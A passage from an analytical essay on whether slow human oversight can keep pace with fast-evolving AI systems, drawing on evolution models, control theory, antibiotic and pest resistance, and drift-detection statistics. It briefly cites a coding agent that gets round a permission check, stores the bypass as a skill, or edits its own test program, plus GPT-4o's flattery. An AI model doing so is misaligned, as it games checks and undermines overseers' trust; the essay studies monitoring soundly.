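Agent-directed evolution adds search. In each generation, the lineage also tries variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the remaining gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten. Adding variants helps less and less because none can close more than half the gap.

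With daily cycles and a 30-day reaction time, the better type in the Darwinian case would have grown from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000 by the time the overseer acted. The two learning lineages would already have finished adapting. So the refund example may understate how much a learning lineage can change in a month.

Lamarckian evolution can also be slower than selection alone. If learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to cut the regret to 1 per cent. For much stricter targets, it is faster than selection alone only if each generation closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap.

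Real searches should also need more cycles than the model predicts, because the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction. In practice, about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code, and AIDE² kept only seven of its 99 rewrites. Trying more variants can also lengthen each cycle if the system has to test them one after another. On the other hand, Lo and Zhao hold the ability to learn and search fixed, and they point out that a system that improves might also get better at improving.

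### When the target is wrong

In the agent-directed model, the evaluator knows what the environment rewards. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target and prove that regret measured against this target falls exactly as fast as it would with a correct one, and that extra variants make it fall faster. They also prove that the true regret never reaches zero and settles at a level that depends only on how wrong the target is. Finally, they prove that the population can still recover if some members have the right behaviour, because reproduction depends on actual outcomes and not on the evaluator.

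How bad the second result is depends on the evaluator's error. Suppose the ideal is 0.6 and the lineage starts at 0.4. If the evaluator aims at 0.5, the true regret falls from 0.081 to 0.020, so the lineage ends up better adapted than it was, though still short of the ideal. If the evaluator aims at 0.3, the true regret rises to 0.192, more than twice its starting value. In both cases the lineage's score keeps improving, and more search gets it to the evaluator's target sooner. So the theorem doesn't show that fast search towards an imperfect target is always harmful, but it does mean an overseer can't tell the two cases apart from the score.

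Recovery can be very slow. If the evaluator aims at 0.5, the type with the right behaviour has a long-run advantage of only 0.020 per generation, and needs roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. The misdirected lineage gets close to its wrong target in about six generations. Recovery is even slower when the target is nearly right, because being exactly right then gives a smaller advantage.

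This recovery also depends on outcomes deciding who survives, and competition between companies does that only weakly.

### Rare variants and small advantages

Even with short cycles, a better type spreads slowly if it starts rare or has only a small advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, gives a minimum for the time a better type needs to overtake a more common one. On average it takes at least

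ln(1/z)/d generations,

where z is the better type's starting size relative to its rival and d is the difference between their growth rates. A type that starts at a hundredth of its rival's size with an advantage of 0.01 needs at least 460 generations.

In the paper's simulations, after people stopped penalising bad behaviour, AI populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to their new long-run mix. A generation is one full cycle of training and deploying a model, which takes about half a year, so the shortest median time would be around 300 years. This counts against the outrunning hypothesis, at least for whole models whose successors differ only slightly.

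This is less reassuring for automated search, where 600 generations take 50 days at two hours per cycle. The simulated types also never learn, and in the other paper learning removed most of the delay from starting rare. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, and the simulation paper presents its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Why a late correction can overshoot

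So far the overseer has acted once, by removing a variant. But many corrections are adjustments, such as loosening a safety filter or changing a weight in a ranking formula, and a late adjustment can make things worse.

Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 100 harmless questions a day, and each day the team loosens it enough to remove half the excess shown in its latest figures. If the figures are up to date, the excess falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If the figures are two days old, the excess reaches zero on the second day, but the team still sees 100 and keeps loosening the filter. By the fourth day, the filter lets through 75 questions a day that it should refuse. The team then tightens it too far, so that it wrongly refuses 56 questions on the tenth day, and the swings gradually get smaller. If the figures are three days old, the swings get bigger, reaching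 125 questions a day wrongly let through and then 150 wrongly refused.

Frank (2018) explains in *Control Theory Tutorial* that a control system acting on an old measurement can overestimate its error, overcompensate, and push itself away from the target. In his simplest example, the system moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the error it had a moment earlier. With no delay it settles smoothly, and with a short delay it swings back and forth before settling. The swings grow instead of dying out once the strength of the correction multiplied by the delay passes about 1.57. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a given delay uses up more of the safety margin when the correcting loop acts faster. An overseer therefore can't make up for a late response by correcting harder.

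Gentler corrections tolerate longer delays, but they may be too weak for a process that grows by itself, as the odds of the refund prompt do. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proves that beyond a certain delay, no controller with a fixed linear rule can keep such a process stable. In the simplest case, that limit is 2 divided by the rate of growth, according to the summary of earlier results in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018).

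While a variant is rare, its share grows at a rate of about s/T, where s is its advantage and T is the cycle length. By analogy, an overseer who adjusts continually needs sR/T to stay below 2, where R is the response time. With an advantage of 0.1, the response time must be under 20 days for daily cycles, 140 days for weekly cycles and 40 hours for two-hour cycles. In the refund example, sR/T is 3 with daily cycles, which is over the limit, and 0.43 with weekly cycles, well under it.

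This limit is only a rough guide. Middleton and Miller say that the controllers that come closest to it are impractical, so a real overseer would need to react faster. But controllers whose rule changes over time can in theory tolerate any delay, and the limit doesn't cover deleting the refund prompt from the library, because that isn't a continual adjustment. The limit matters most when the overseer can only adjust a system and can't switch off the faulty part.

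A slow overseer could also act on a forecast. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis of AI systems, discusses this option but notes that people may predict a complex, fast system poorly. In the refund example, if head office estimated the advantage at 0.05 when it was really 0.1, it would expect the prompt to reach 33 per cent of teams in 30 days, but the prompt would reach 69 per cent.

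### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that s is constant, but in Chevin's account a variant's advantage can change with the size of the population and with how common the variant is. In one of his cases, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the population fills the available space. The refund prompt's advantage could also shrink, because the teams with the most demanding customers would switch first and the remaining teams would gain less. If the advantage vanished once half the teams had switched, the prompt would spread no further, however slow head office was. But popularity can also lead to more copying, in which case s would rise and the formula would underestimate the spread.

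Luck also matters, especially over short periods. In Lo and Zhao's example, the better type gains 0.081 in log-odds per generation on average, but in any single generation it gains or loses 0.405. After 30 generations, it is rarer than at the start in about one run in ten. An overseer who watches a single lineage for a month could therefore misjudge whether it is becoming more or less common.

The second assumption is that the overseer knows when to act. The 30 days in the worked example start when head office notices the prompt, so they leave out the time it took to notice. If the prompt started with a single team and cycles are daily, it took 47 days to reach 10 per cent, which makes the full reaction time 77 days. If head office had not noticed until 30 per cent, the prompt would have reached 90 per cent 30 days later.

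An overseer who notices a variant must also judge whether it calls for intervention. Head office should act at once on any use of a prompt that makes the AI promise unapproved refunds, but nobody may know what share is too high for a prompt that merely makes its answers short. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) tries to calculate the right moment to intervene in a project where incidents caused by an AI system can trigger further incidents. It weighs the burden of human involvement against the harm of letting incidents pile up. Using the method in practice would require reliable records of incidents and good measurements of how much supervision helps, according to the paper, and few overseers are likely to have both.

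Finally, the formula assumes that a removal ends the problem. If head office can delete the prompt, its share drops to almost nothing in a day, apart from the teams that kept a copy or built their own prompt on it. Sometimes an overseer can only change the incentives, for example by no longer counting ratings from customers who were promised a refund. If that turned the prompt's advantage of 0.1 into an equal disadvantage, its share would take 30 days to fall from 69 per cent back to 10 with daily cycles. With a disadvantage of 0.02, it would take 150 days. In Lo and Zhao's companion paper, too, recovery can take longer the longer the wrong type has had the advantage. Either way, the company still has to pay or refuse all the refunds that its assistant promised in the meantime.

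## What does resistance to antibiotics and pesticides show?

The refund prompt is a made-up example, but for about eighty years doctors and farmers have faced real harmful variants that spread by copying. Bacteria divide within hours and many insects breed within weeks, while a new antibiotic usually takes ten years or more to develop. Resistance to antibiotics and pesticides has the longest records of any case where slow institutions have had to respond to fast selection.

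### How resistance spreads

Resistant bacteria often exist before anyone uses the drug. Cantón and Morosini (2011), in *Emergence and spread of antibiotic resistance following exposure to antibiotics*, explain that a tiny fraction of a susceptible population, sometimes less than one cell in a billion, has protective mutations. Suppose an infection contains ten billion bacteria, ten of them resistant, and a course of antibiotics kills all but a thousand of the others. The odds of resistance go from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a rise of 16 in log-odds from one treatment. The refund prompt would take 160 cycles to rise as much. The surviving bacteria then multiply with little competition.

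Bacteria can also get resistance from other species. *Fighting microbial drug resistance* (Perron, Inglis and colleagues, 2015) describes genes that let bacteria pump a drug out of the cell or destroy it. Many of these genes sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another. Researchers have found resistance genes in permafrost thousands of years old, so resistance to a drug that is new to medicine may already be common in soil. In 1940, before penicillin reached the market, scientists found a bacterial enzyme that disabled it. Staphylococci that made such enzymes soon outnumbered susceptible ones in London's hospitals, and doctors stopped relying on penicillin to treat staphylococcal infections.

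### Ten days on a giant plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed the process on a plate 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. The plate held bands of jelly with increasing doses of the antibiotic trimethoprim towards the middle, covered by a softer layer that bacteria can swim through. The ends contained no drug. Moving inwards, the bands had 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli*.

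The researchers put *E. coli* at the ends and photographed the plate at intervals. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they could not grow in. When a mutant appeared that could grow there, its descendants spread through that band and stopped at the next. The bacteria reached the middle in ten days, or at most about 720 generations. In a second plate with ciprofloxacin, whose doses went up to 20,000 times the normal limit, they took 12 days. Bacteria from the middle could withstand 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as the original bacteria, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin.

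Some lineages lost part of their ability to correct copying errors and mutated much faster, but they reached the highest dose at about the same time as the others. The size of the increases in dose mattered more. When the researchers put the highest dose right next to the drug-free area, no lineage spread into it. Adding one band of moderate dose in between let bacteria reach the highest dose, unless the moderate dose was too high. A mutant with partial resistance can multiply in a moderate dose, and the larger its population, the more likely it is to produce a highly resistant mutant.

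Later plate experiments gave similar times. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, *E. coli* overcame the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days. But a plate test with a single laboratory strain leaves out gene transfer, a major route to resistance in hospitals. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* acknowledges this limitation in its own plate experiments.

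### How long drugs last

A table in *About Antibiotic Resistance*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists when drugs came out and when scientists identified a germ that resisted them. Three of the drugs below (amphotericin B, fluconazole and caspofungin) treat fungal infections.

| Drug | Released | Resistant germ identified | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphotericin B | 1959 | *Candida auris*, 2016 | 57 |
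| Methicillin | 1960 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, 1960 | 0 |
| Cefotaxime | 1980 | *E. coli*, 1983 | 3 |
| Azithromycin | 1980 | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, 2011 | 31 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, 1996 | 11 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1987 | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, 2007 | 20 |
| Fluconazole | 1990 | *Candida*, 1988 | −2 |
| Caspofungin | 2001 | *Candida*, 2004 | 3 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, 2004 | 1 |
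| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, 2015 | 0 |

The median gap is three years. Perron and colleagues go further, saying that resistance to every licensed antibiotic has arisen within a few years of clinical use. The long gaps in the table don't contradict this, because each row covers one germ, and another germ may have become resistant to the same drug earlier.

A drug with a three-year gap can remain useful for decades. Scientists identified *E. coli* that resisted cefotaxime in 1983. Forty years later, more than 40 per cent of *E. coli* in bloodstream infections worldwide resisted third-generation cephalosporins, the group that includes cefotaxime, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). These drugs are still the first choice for such infections. A bacterial lineage can become resistant in days, but resistance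 can take decades to spread worldwide.

Companies can develop many drugs in parallel, so the ten years of development matter less than whether new drugs arrive as quickly as old ones fail. Resistance also slows the arrival of new drugs, because a drug that may soon stop working earns less. Perron and colleagues report that commercial investment in antibiotics is drying up.

### What surveillance has found

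The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment, a figure it repeated in November 2026 in *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). In WHO's South-East Asia and Eastern Mediterranean regions, one in three was resistant. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40 per cent of the combinations of germ and drug that WHO tracked, typically by 5 to 15 per cent a year. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports that resistant infections caused more than a million deaths in 2021 and that WHO expects about another 39 million by 2050.

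The estimates are based on incomplete data. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections and covers 93 combinations of infection, germ and drug, but gives trends for only 16. Almost half of all countries reported no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data.

Europe has much better data, and resistant infections are rising there too. Its health authorities aimed to cut resistant *Klebsiella* infections by 5 per cent from their 2019 level. *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that these infections had instead risen by 72 per cent by 2025, or about 9.5 per cent a year. Infections with cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli*, which were supposed to fall by 10 per cent, rose by 16 per cent.

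In this case the overseers had plenty of warning. The number of countries with a plan against resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 in 2026, but only 22 per cent of countries say their plan is fully funded and fully in operation. Detection and action are two of the five steps of reaction time. For cefotaxime, detection came decades early, but action is still incomplete, so faster detection alone would probably not have changed much.

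### Insects and Bt crops

Insecticides have a similar history. Houseflies were resisting DDT within a few years of its first wide use in the 1940s. Records of resistance are more systematic for Bt crops, which farmers have planted since 1996. These varieties of cotton, maize and soya carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that infects insects. The plants make a toxin that kills certain pests by binding to their gut, and a mutation that prevents this binding can make a pest resistant.

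In 1997, modellers thought pests could evolve resistance in as little as three years. Bruce Tabashnik and Yves Carrière of the University of Arizona later examined 36 cases, each covering one pest species, one toxin and one country. By 2016, pests had evolved resistance in 16 of them, after just over five years on average (Genetic Literacy Project, 2017). In 17 others there was no resistance, sometimes even after 20 years. The five-year average leaves out these 17 cases, so it is too low, like the seven-year figure for company lifetimes.

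The number of cases of insect resistance to Bt crops is growing. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* counts 3 in 2005 and 26 by 2020. The latest count, in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025), is 30 cases in seven countries.

### How a refuge works

A refuge is an area of ordinary crops that farmers plant near Bt crops so that some susceptible insects survive. Resistant insects can then mate with susceptible ones instead of with each other, which slows the spread of resistance.

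Suppose that one in a thousand copies of a gene in a moth population gives resistance to a toxin. *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* cites frequencies of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in two moth species before Bt crops arrived. Each larva has two copies of the gene. If it survives the toxin only if both copies give resistance, one larva in a million can survive.

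If 100 million larvae all feed on Bt cotton, 100 survive, mate with one another and produce a fully resistant next generation. If 5 per cent of the larvae feed in a refuge instead, 95 resistant moths emerge from the Bt fields and about 5 million moths, nearly all susceptible, emerge from the refuge. The resistant moths will almost certainly mate with susceptible ones. Their offspring inherit only one resistant copy, so Bt cotton kills them. The share of resistant copies rises from 0.1 to about 0.102 per cent.

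If the same thing happens every generation, more than half of the larvae are resistant after 59 generations. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, has five generations a year in Arizona, so this would take almost 12 years. With a 25 per cent refuge, it would take about 340 generations, or nearly 70 years.

The refuge reduces the selection advantage, s, but doesn't change the cycle time. As resistant copies become more common, resistant moths mate with each other more often and s grows. In the 5 per cent example, one larva in 200 is resistant after 56 generations, and the share rises to 2 per cent, 16 per cent and 73 per cent in the next three. A farmer who waited until the damage was visible would have little more than half a year to respond, after eleven years of seeing almost no change.

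The calculation assumes that moths from all fields mate at random and that a single copy of the resistance gene gives no protection. If one copy does give some protection, the refuge has to be larger. According to *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), a large enough refuge can make up for some such unfavourable conditions.

### Places with and without refuges

The table uses results that Tabashnik collected for five combinations of place and pest.

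| Place | Pest | Refuge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-western United States | Pink bollworm | Non-Bt cotton from 1996 to 2005, then mass releases of sterile moths | No resistance, and officials declared the pest eradicated in 2018 |
| China | Pink bollworm | Scarce at first, later about 25 per cent | Low-level resistance rose, then fell |
| India | Pink bollworm | Scarce | Resistance to two toxins in under ten years |
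| Australia | Two species of cotton bollworm | 70 per cent from 1996 to 2003 | Still susceptible to all three toxins in use |
| United States | A related bollworm | At least 4 per cent from 1996 to 2010 | Resistance to one toxin by 2002, later to two |

These countries differ in climate, other host plants and how farmers spray, as well as in their refuges. China is the cleanest test because its refuge changed while the country and the pest stayed the same. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, explain that farmers there began planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton. A quarter of those plants had no toxin gene, so every field contained its own refuge. The farmers did this to save money or get better crops, apparently without knowing that it affected resistance. Since they weren't reacting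 to resistance, its decline is good evidence that the refuge worked.

The American programme against pink bollworm replaced the refuge with a stronger measure, the release of sterile moths. From 2006 to 2014, it released 11.4 billion of them over Arizona's cotton, so any rare resistant moth would mostly meet sterile partners. Farmers could then plant nearly all their land with Bt cotton. Inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018.

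Refuges depend on farmers giving up some protection for a benefit they share with their neighbours. All American growers planted the required refuge in the first year of Bt cotton, according to ICAC (2007), an international body for cotton-producing and cotton-trading countries. Compliance fell by about 5 per cent in each of the next two years and never returned to 100 per cent, despite constant reminders from the industry. China's accidental refuge avoided this problem because it covered its own costs.

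### Can new toxins keep up instead?

The alternative to weakening selection is to replace each product as it fails. Australia and the United States both added toxins to Bt cotton, with different results. In the United States, researchers found bollworms resistant to the first Bt toxin in 2002, and a two-toxin cotton came out the next year. But farmers kept planting the single-toxin cotton alongside it until 2010. Because the insects were already resistant to one toxin, the new plants relied mostly on the other, which eventually failed too. Australian farmers switched entirely to two-toxin cotton by 2004, while the insects were still susceptible to both toxins. They switched to three toxins in 2016, again before resistance to the first two had become a problem.

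Baym and colleagues' plate may help explain the difference. Their bacteria could not cross directly to the highest dose but could reach it through a moderate one. The single-toxin cotton gave American bollworms a similar intermediate step, because it let them adapt to one toxin at a time.

Australia used both refuges and new toxins, so this comparison doesn't show that refuges work better than new toxins. Replacement worked there because a large refuge had kept the old toxin effective until the new one was ready, and two effective toxins are much harder to resist than one. American farmers got the second toxin a year earlier than Australian farmers, so the speed of replacement can't explain the difference in outcomes. The bollworm species also differ, which could explain part of it.

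Most pests in most places remain susceptible to Bt. *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, a review of 161 studies, lists factors that delay resistance, including abundant refuges, multiple toxins, and a large fitness disadvantage for resistant insects.

### Resistance after the drug is gone

Using fewer antibiotics also weakens selection for resistance. Resistance often persists, even though it should decline because many resistance mutations slow a bacterium's growth when no drug is present.

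*Persistence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial populations* (Andersson and Hughes, 2011) describes a trial in the Swedish county of Kronoberg that cut the use of drugs containing trimethoprim by 85 per cent over two years. Resistance in *E. coli* barely changed. The trial's researchers calculated that it would take 12 years of reduced use to bring resistance down from 12 per cent to 8, a disadvantage of about 0.04 a year in log-odds. In the earlier example, the refund prompt declined almost 200 times faster under the milder of the two penalties.

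Britain cut its use of co-trimoxazole, which contains the drug sulfamethoxazole, by 97 per cent between 1991 and 1999. Resistance to sulfamethoxazole did not fall, and was still stable in 2004. Two nationwide studies, in Finland and Iceland, did find less resistance after doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics. Other researchers reanalysed the data and concluded that unrelated strains may simply have replaced the resistant ones.

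Andersson and Hughes give several reasons why resistance can persist after use of a drug falls. Further mutations can restore a resistant bacterium's growth without removing its resistance, and these arise much more often than mutations that reverse the resistance. One plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs, so continued use of any of them maintains resistance to all. In Britain, the sulfamethoxazole resistance gene was next to genes for resistance to other drugs, and at least one plasmid that carried it made *E. coli* grow better even without drugs.

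MacLean and Vogwill argue in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* that clinical studies usually find a decline in resistance after antibiotic use stops, and that laboratory experiments overstate how easily bacteria compensate for the harm resistance does them. Evidence from China supports their view. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* reports that after China banned the antibiotic colistin from animal feed in 2017, the share of *E. coli* from people that resisted it fell from 19 to 5 per cent.

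The two views can both be right if resistance harms some bacteria more than others. In *Driving factors for beta-lactam resistance gene amplification during de novo resistance evolution*, researchers grew resistant *E. coli* without any drug for 15 days. The strains kept their resistance if it did them little harm and lost some of it if it did more. This harm may also explain why some drugs stay effective for longer. *Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* reports that resistance to the drug may slow bacterial growth by 2 to 10 per cent, although researchers still dispute the size of the effect and whether it matters in patients.

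Andersson and Hughes note that resistance in a hospital can fall within weeks or months of a cut in antibiotic use, because new patients bring in susceptible bacteria. A country has no such supply, so resistance there falls only as susceptible bacteria outgrow resistant ones. Withdrawing a drug is therefore worth trying, but a health service can't count on it to reverse resistance.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

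Useful traits move between AI lineages as resistance genes do between bacteria, for example when a company trains its model on a rival's outputs. Compensation also happens in software. A company that has rewritten its prompts to suit a model's odd behaviour will have to rewrite them again if the developer fixes that behaviour, so each such adjustment makes the fault harder to remove.

The largest difference is that bacteria have no developer to approve or reverse changes such as the mutations that made *Klebsiella* resistant. Nobody can replace the bacteria in the world's hospitals with the strains of 1940, but OpenAI could withdraw its faulty o4-mini snapshot from every user at once because it controlled the copies. Persistence after withdrawal is mainly a problem for AI systems that people can copy and run outside a developer's control.

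Resistance also has a different cause. It spreads because a drug favours the bacteria it fails to kill, whereas much AI drift is not a response to oversight. GPT-4o's flattery came from training and tests that rewarded pleasing answers, and checking the model for flattery would not by itself have made it more flattering. Checks do act like a drug when people use them to decide which systems may be copied, because systems whose faults the checks miss then have an advantage.

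Refuges don't carry over directly to AI systems either. They work because a moth has two parents, so susceptible moths dilute resistance in the next generation. A holdout group can reveal a problem in a new ranking but doesn't dilute it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive comes a little closer, since it keeps weaker agents available as parents.

The comparison is also too optimistic about warning time. Cefotaxime resistance took decades to spread, but a full launch of an AI system reaches every user at once, so a company's overseers would not get the long warning that doctors had.

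## Do many short cycles make drift easier to notice?

An AI company can test any version of its system at any time, which a hospital cannot do with its bacteria. According to the feedback hypothesis, many small and visible steps make these tests more informative. This is largely true for a sudden fault with one cause, but for slow drift it depends heavily on which earlier version the company compares against.

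### Fewer suspects

Suppose the furniture shop changes one sentence of its prompt every week, while a rival shop releases 26 changes together every half-year. If complaints jump after a release, the furniture shop has only one change to suspect, and it can restore the previous sentence and lose a week's work. The rival has to search through 26 changes. It can undo half of them, see whether the complaints stop, and keep halving the group that contains the bad change, but this takes up to five rounds, each long enough to collect new chats. The furniture shop also gets 26 sets of results from real customers in the time the rival gets one.

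The best-known evidence for small steps comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams. In its 2019 report, the strongest teams released new code on demand, often several times a day. At most 15 per cent of their releases caused a failure that needed repair, and they usually restored service within an hour. The weakest teams released between once a month and once every six months. About half of their releases failed, and repairs took between a week and a month.

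These are survey answers, so they can't show that frequent releases caused the reliability. A team with good automated tests can release often and break less. DORA also used these same measures to sort the teams into groups, and frequent releases don't always go with fewer failures. In the 2024 report, the second-best group released more often than the third but had twice its failure rate, 20 per cent against 10. That report also linked heavier use of AI to less stable releases. DORA suspected that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so each release gets bigger.

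More importantly, DORA counts failures that somebody noticed, such as a crash or a broken page. Its findings support the claim that small steps speed up repair, but they provide little evidence about faults that make the dashboard look better, like the sentence that stopped the furniture shop's assistant from mentioning the 14-day limit.

### Replaying evolution

The last change is a good place to look first, but it isn't always the cause. Lenski's bacteria live in flasks with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. By generation 31,500, one of the twelve populations contained bacteria that could eat citrate. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski wanted to know whether this had required one extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary one that worked only because of earlier changes. In a study published in 2008, they thawed frozen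 samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again.

The researchers found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate-eaters significantly more often. The researchers concluded that an enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, almost five years of daily transfers before anyone could have seen its effect.

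Someone who examined only the latest mutation would have missed half of the explanation. The researchers could find the rest because the laboratory had kept old samples, and an AI company that keeps its old versions can look back in the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing saved versions whenever someone discovers a new kind of failure, because the failure may be older than the last update. In one of its examples, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and stores it as a reusable skill. Later tasks use the skill, so the failure may appear long after the change that caused it.

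### Why neighbouring versions look alike

Suppose a chat model agrees with a user's false claim in 10 per cent of test conversations, and each release adds one percentage point. After ten releases, the rate has doubled. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two versions, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

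prompts for each version, where p and q are the two rates and 7.85 follows from the 80 and 5 per cent. The gap is squared, so a gap ten times as wide needs roughly a hundredth of the prompts.

| Compare the 10 per cent version with | Rate | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|---|
| The next release | 11% | about 15,000 |
| The second release after it | 12% | about 3,800 |
| The third | 13% | about 1,800 |
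| The fifth | 15% | about 680 |
| The tenth | 20% | about 200 |

A company that runs 200 prompts and compares each release only with the one before has about a 6 per cent chance of flagging any single step, compared with 5 per cent if nothing had changed. More likely than not, it would approve all ten releases. If the same rise had come in a single release, the company would probably have caught it with 200 prompts. Splitting a change into small steps therefore makes each step harder to detect, and only comparison with a fixed baseline shows the total.

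Once the company has measured the baseline rate precisely, using many thousands of prompts, it needs only about 86 new prompts to detect the rise to 20 per cent.

How much the larger numbers matter depends on whether a program or a person grades the answers. With a program, 15,000 short conversations might cost $60, at $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written. A person who spent a minute on each would need 250 hours, compared with a little over three hours for 200 conversations. Rare failures are expensive to detect with either grader, because detecting a rise from one conversation in 10,000 to two takes about 235,000 prompts for each version.

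Comparing with the baseline also doesn't show which release caused the rise. If one release caused all of it, the company can find that release by testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This takes at most four tests for ten releases, and would take seven for AIDE²'s 99 proposed rewrites. But if every release added one point, no single release is responsible, and measuring any one release's share again takes 15,000 prompts. A company that had made all ten changes in one release would have the same problem.

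A fixed baseline also requires a fixed test. If the company replaces the model that grades the answers, the score can change even though the tested model hasn't. Gong and colleagues propose comparing all versions under one common reference evaluator. When the evaluator has to change, the company can score the same versions with both the old and new evaluators for a while, as a laboratory does when it replaces an instrument. Gong and colleagues also want testers to keep looking for failures that the old questions miss. For instance, a coding agent's score on a permission test would improve if it stopped getting round permission checks and started editing the program that tests it instead.

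### When to sound the alarm

Testing every release against the baseline also produces false alarms. At the 5 per cent standard, fifty tests of an unchanged model produce two or three on average. Testing each release separately wastes information too, because several slightly bad results in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them.

The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. For each release, the tester counts the bad answers, x, subtracts a reference value, k, and adds the result to a running total:

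C = max(0, previous C + x − k).

The tester raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold, h. The zero in the formula prevents a long run of good results from accumulating, which could hide a later fault.

In the example, 200 prompts should produce 20 bad answers at the baseline rate of 10 per cent. A tester who wants to catch a rise to 12 per cent, or 24 bad answers, would set k at 22, halfway between 20 and 24. The table shows the total if every release gives exactly the expected number of bad answers.

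| Release | Bad answers in 200 | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 10 | 30 |

With a threshold of 10, the alarm sounds at the fourth release, when the rate is 14 per cent. A model that never changed would set it off about once in 50 releases. A threshold of 25 delays the alarm until the sixth release but cuts false alarms to fewer than one in 1,000 releases. In practice, chance would shift the alarm by a release or two either way.

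The best threshold depends on the cycle time. With one release every two months, one false alarm per 50 releases is one in about eight years, so the low threshold is easily worth it. In an automated search with two-hour cycles, 50 cycles take about four days. An overseer tracking 100 behaviours there would get a false alarm every hour with the low threshold and about one a day with the high one. Waiting for two more cycles takes only four hours, but those cycles will have built on the fault.

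### What outsiders can detect

An outside auditor often doesn't know that a new version exists. Until recently, finding out meant sending a model hundreds of questions, which costs too much to repeat every hour. One volunteer project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether the model behind an API has changed, for 14 cents a year per model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token of reply and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several requests and compare the averages from two different times. To test whether the difference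 is more than noise, they repeatedly shuffle all the requests into two random groups and count how often those groups differ by at least as much.

The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). When comparing an altered copy with the original, the method gave the altered copy the higher score 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A short algebra exam reached 87.8 per cent and would cost $332 a year to run hourly. The method reliably detected a single step of further training on a single conversation. Like the competing methods, it had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and changes a model's numbers far less.

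They then checked 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one a year for each service. All but three affected open-weight models, which several companies may host under the same name and users might expect to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which is consistent with its promise about dated snapshots. When the researchers asked providers about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

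This live monitoring compared each day's numbers with those from the day before, so it is better suited to detecting sudden replacements and could miss a slow drift. The researchers mention CUSUM as a possible improvement. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities.

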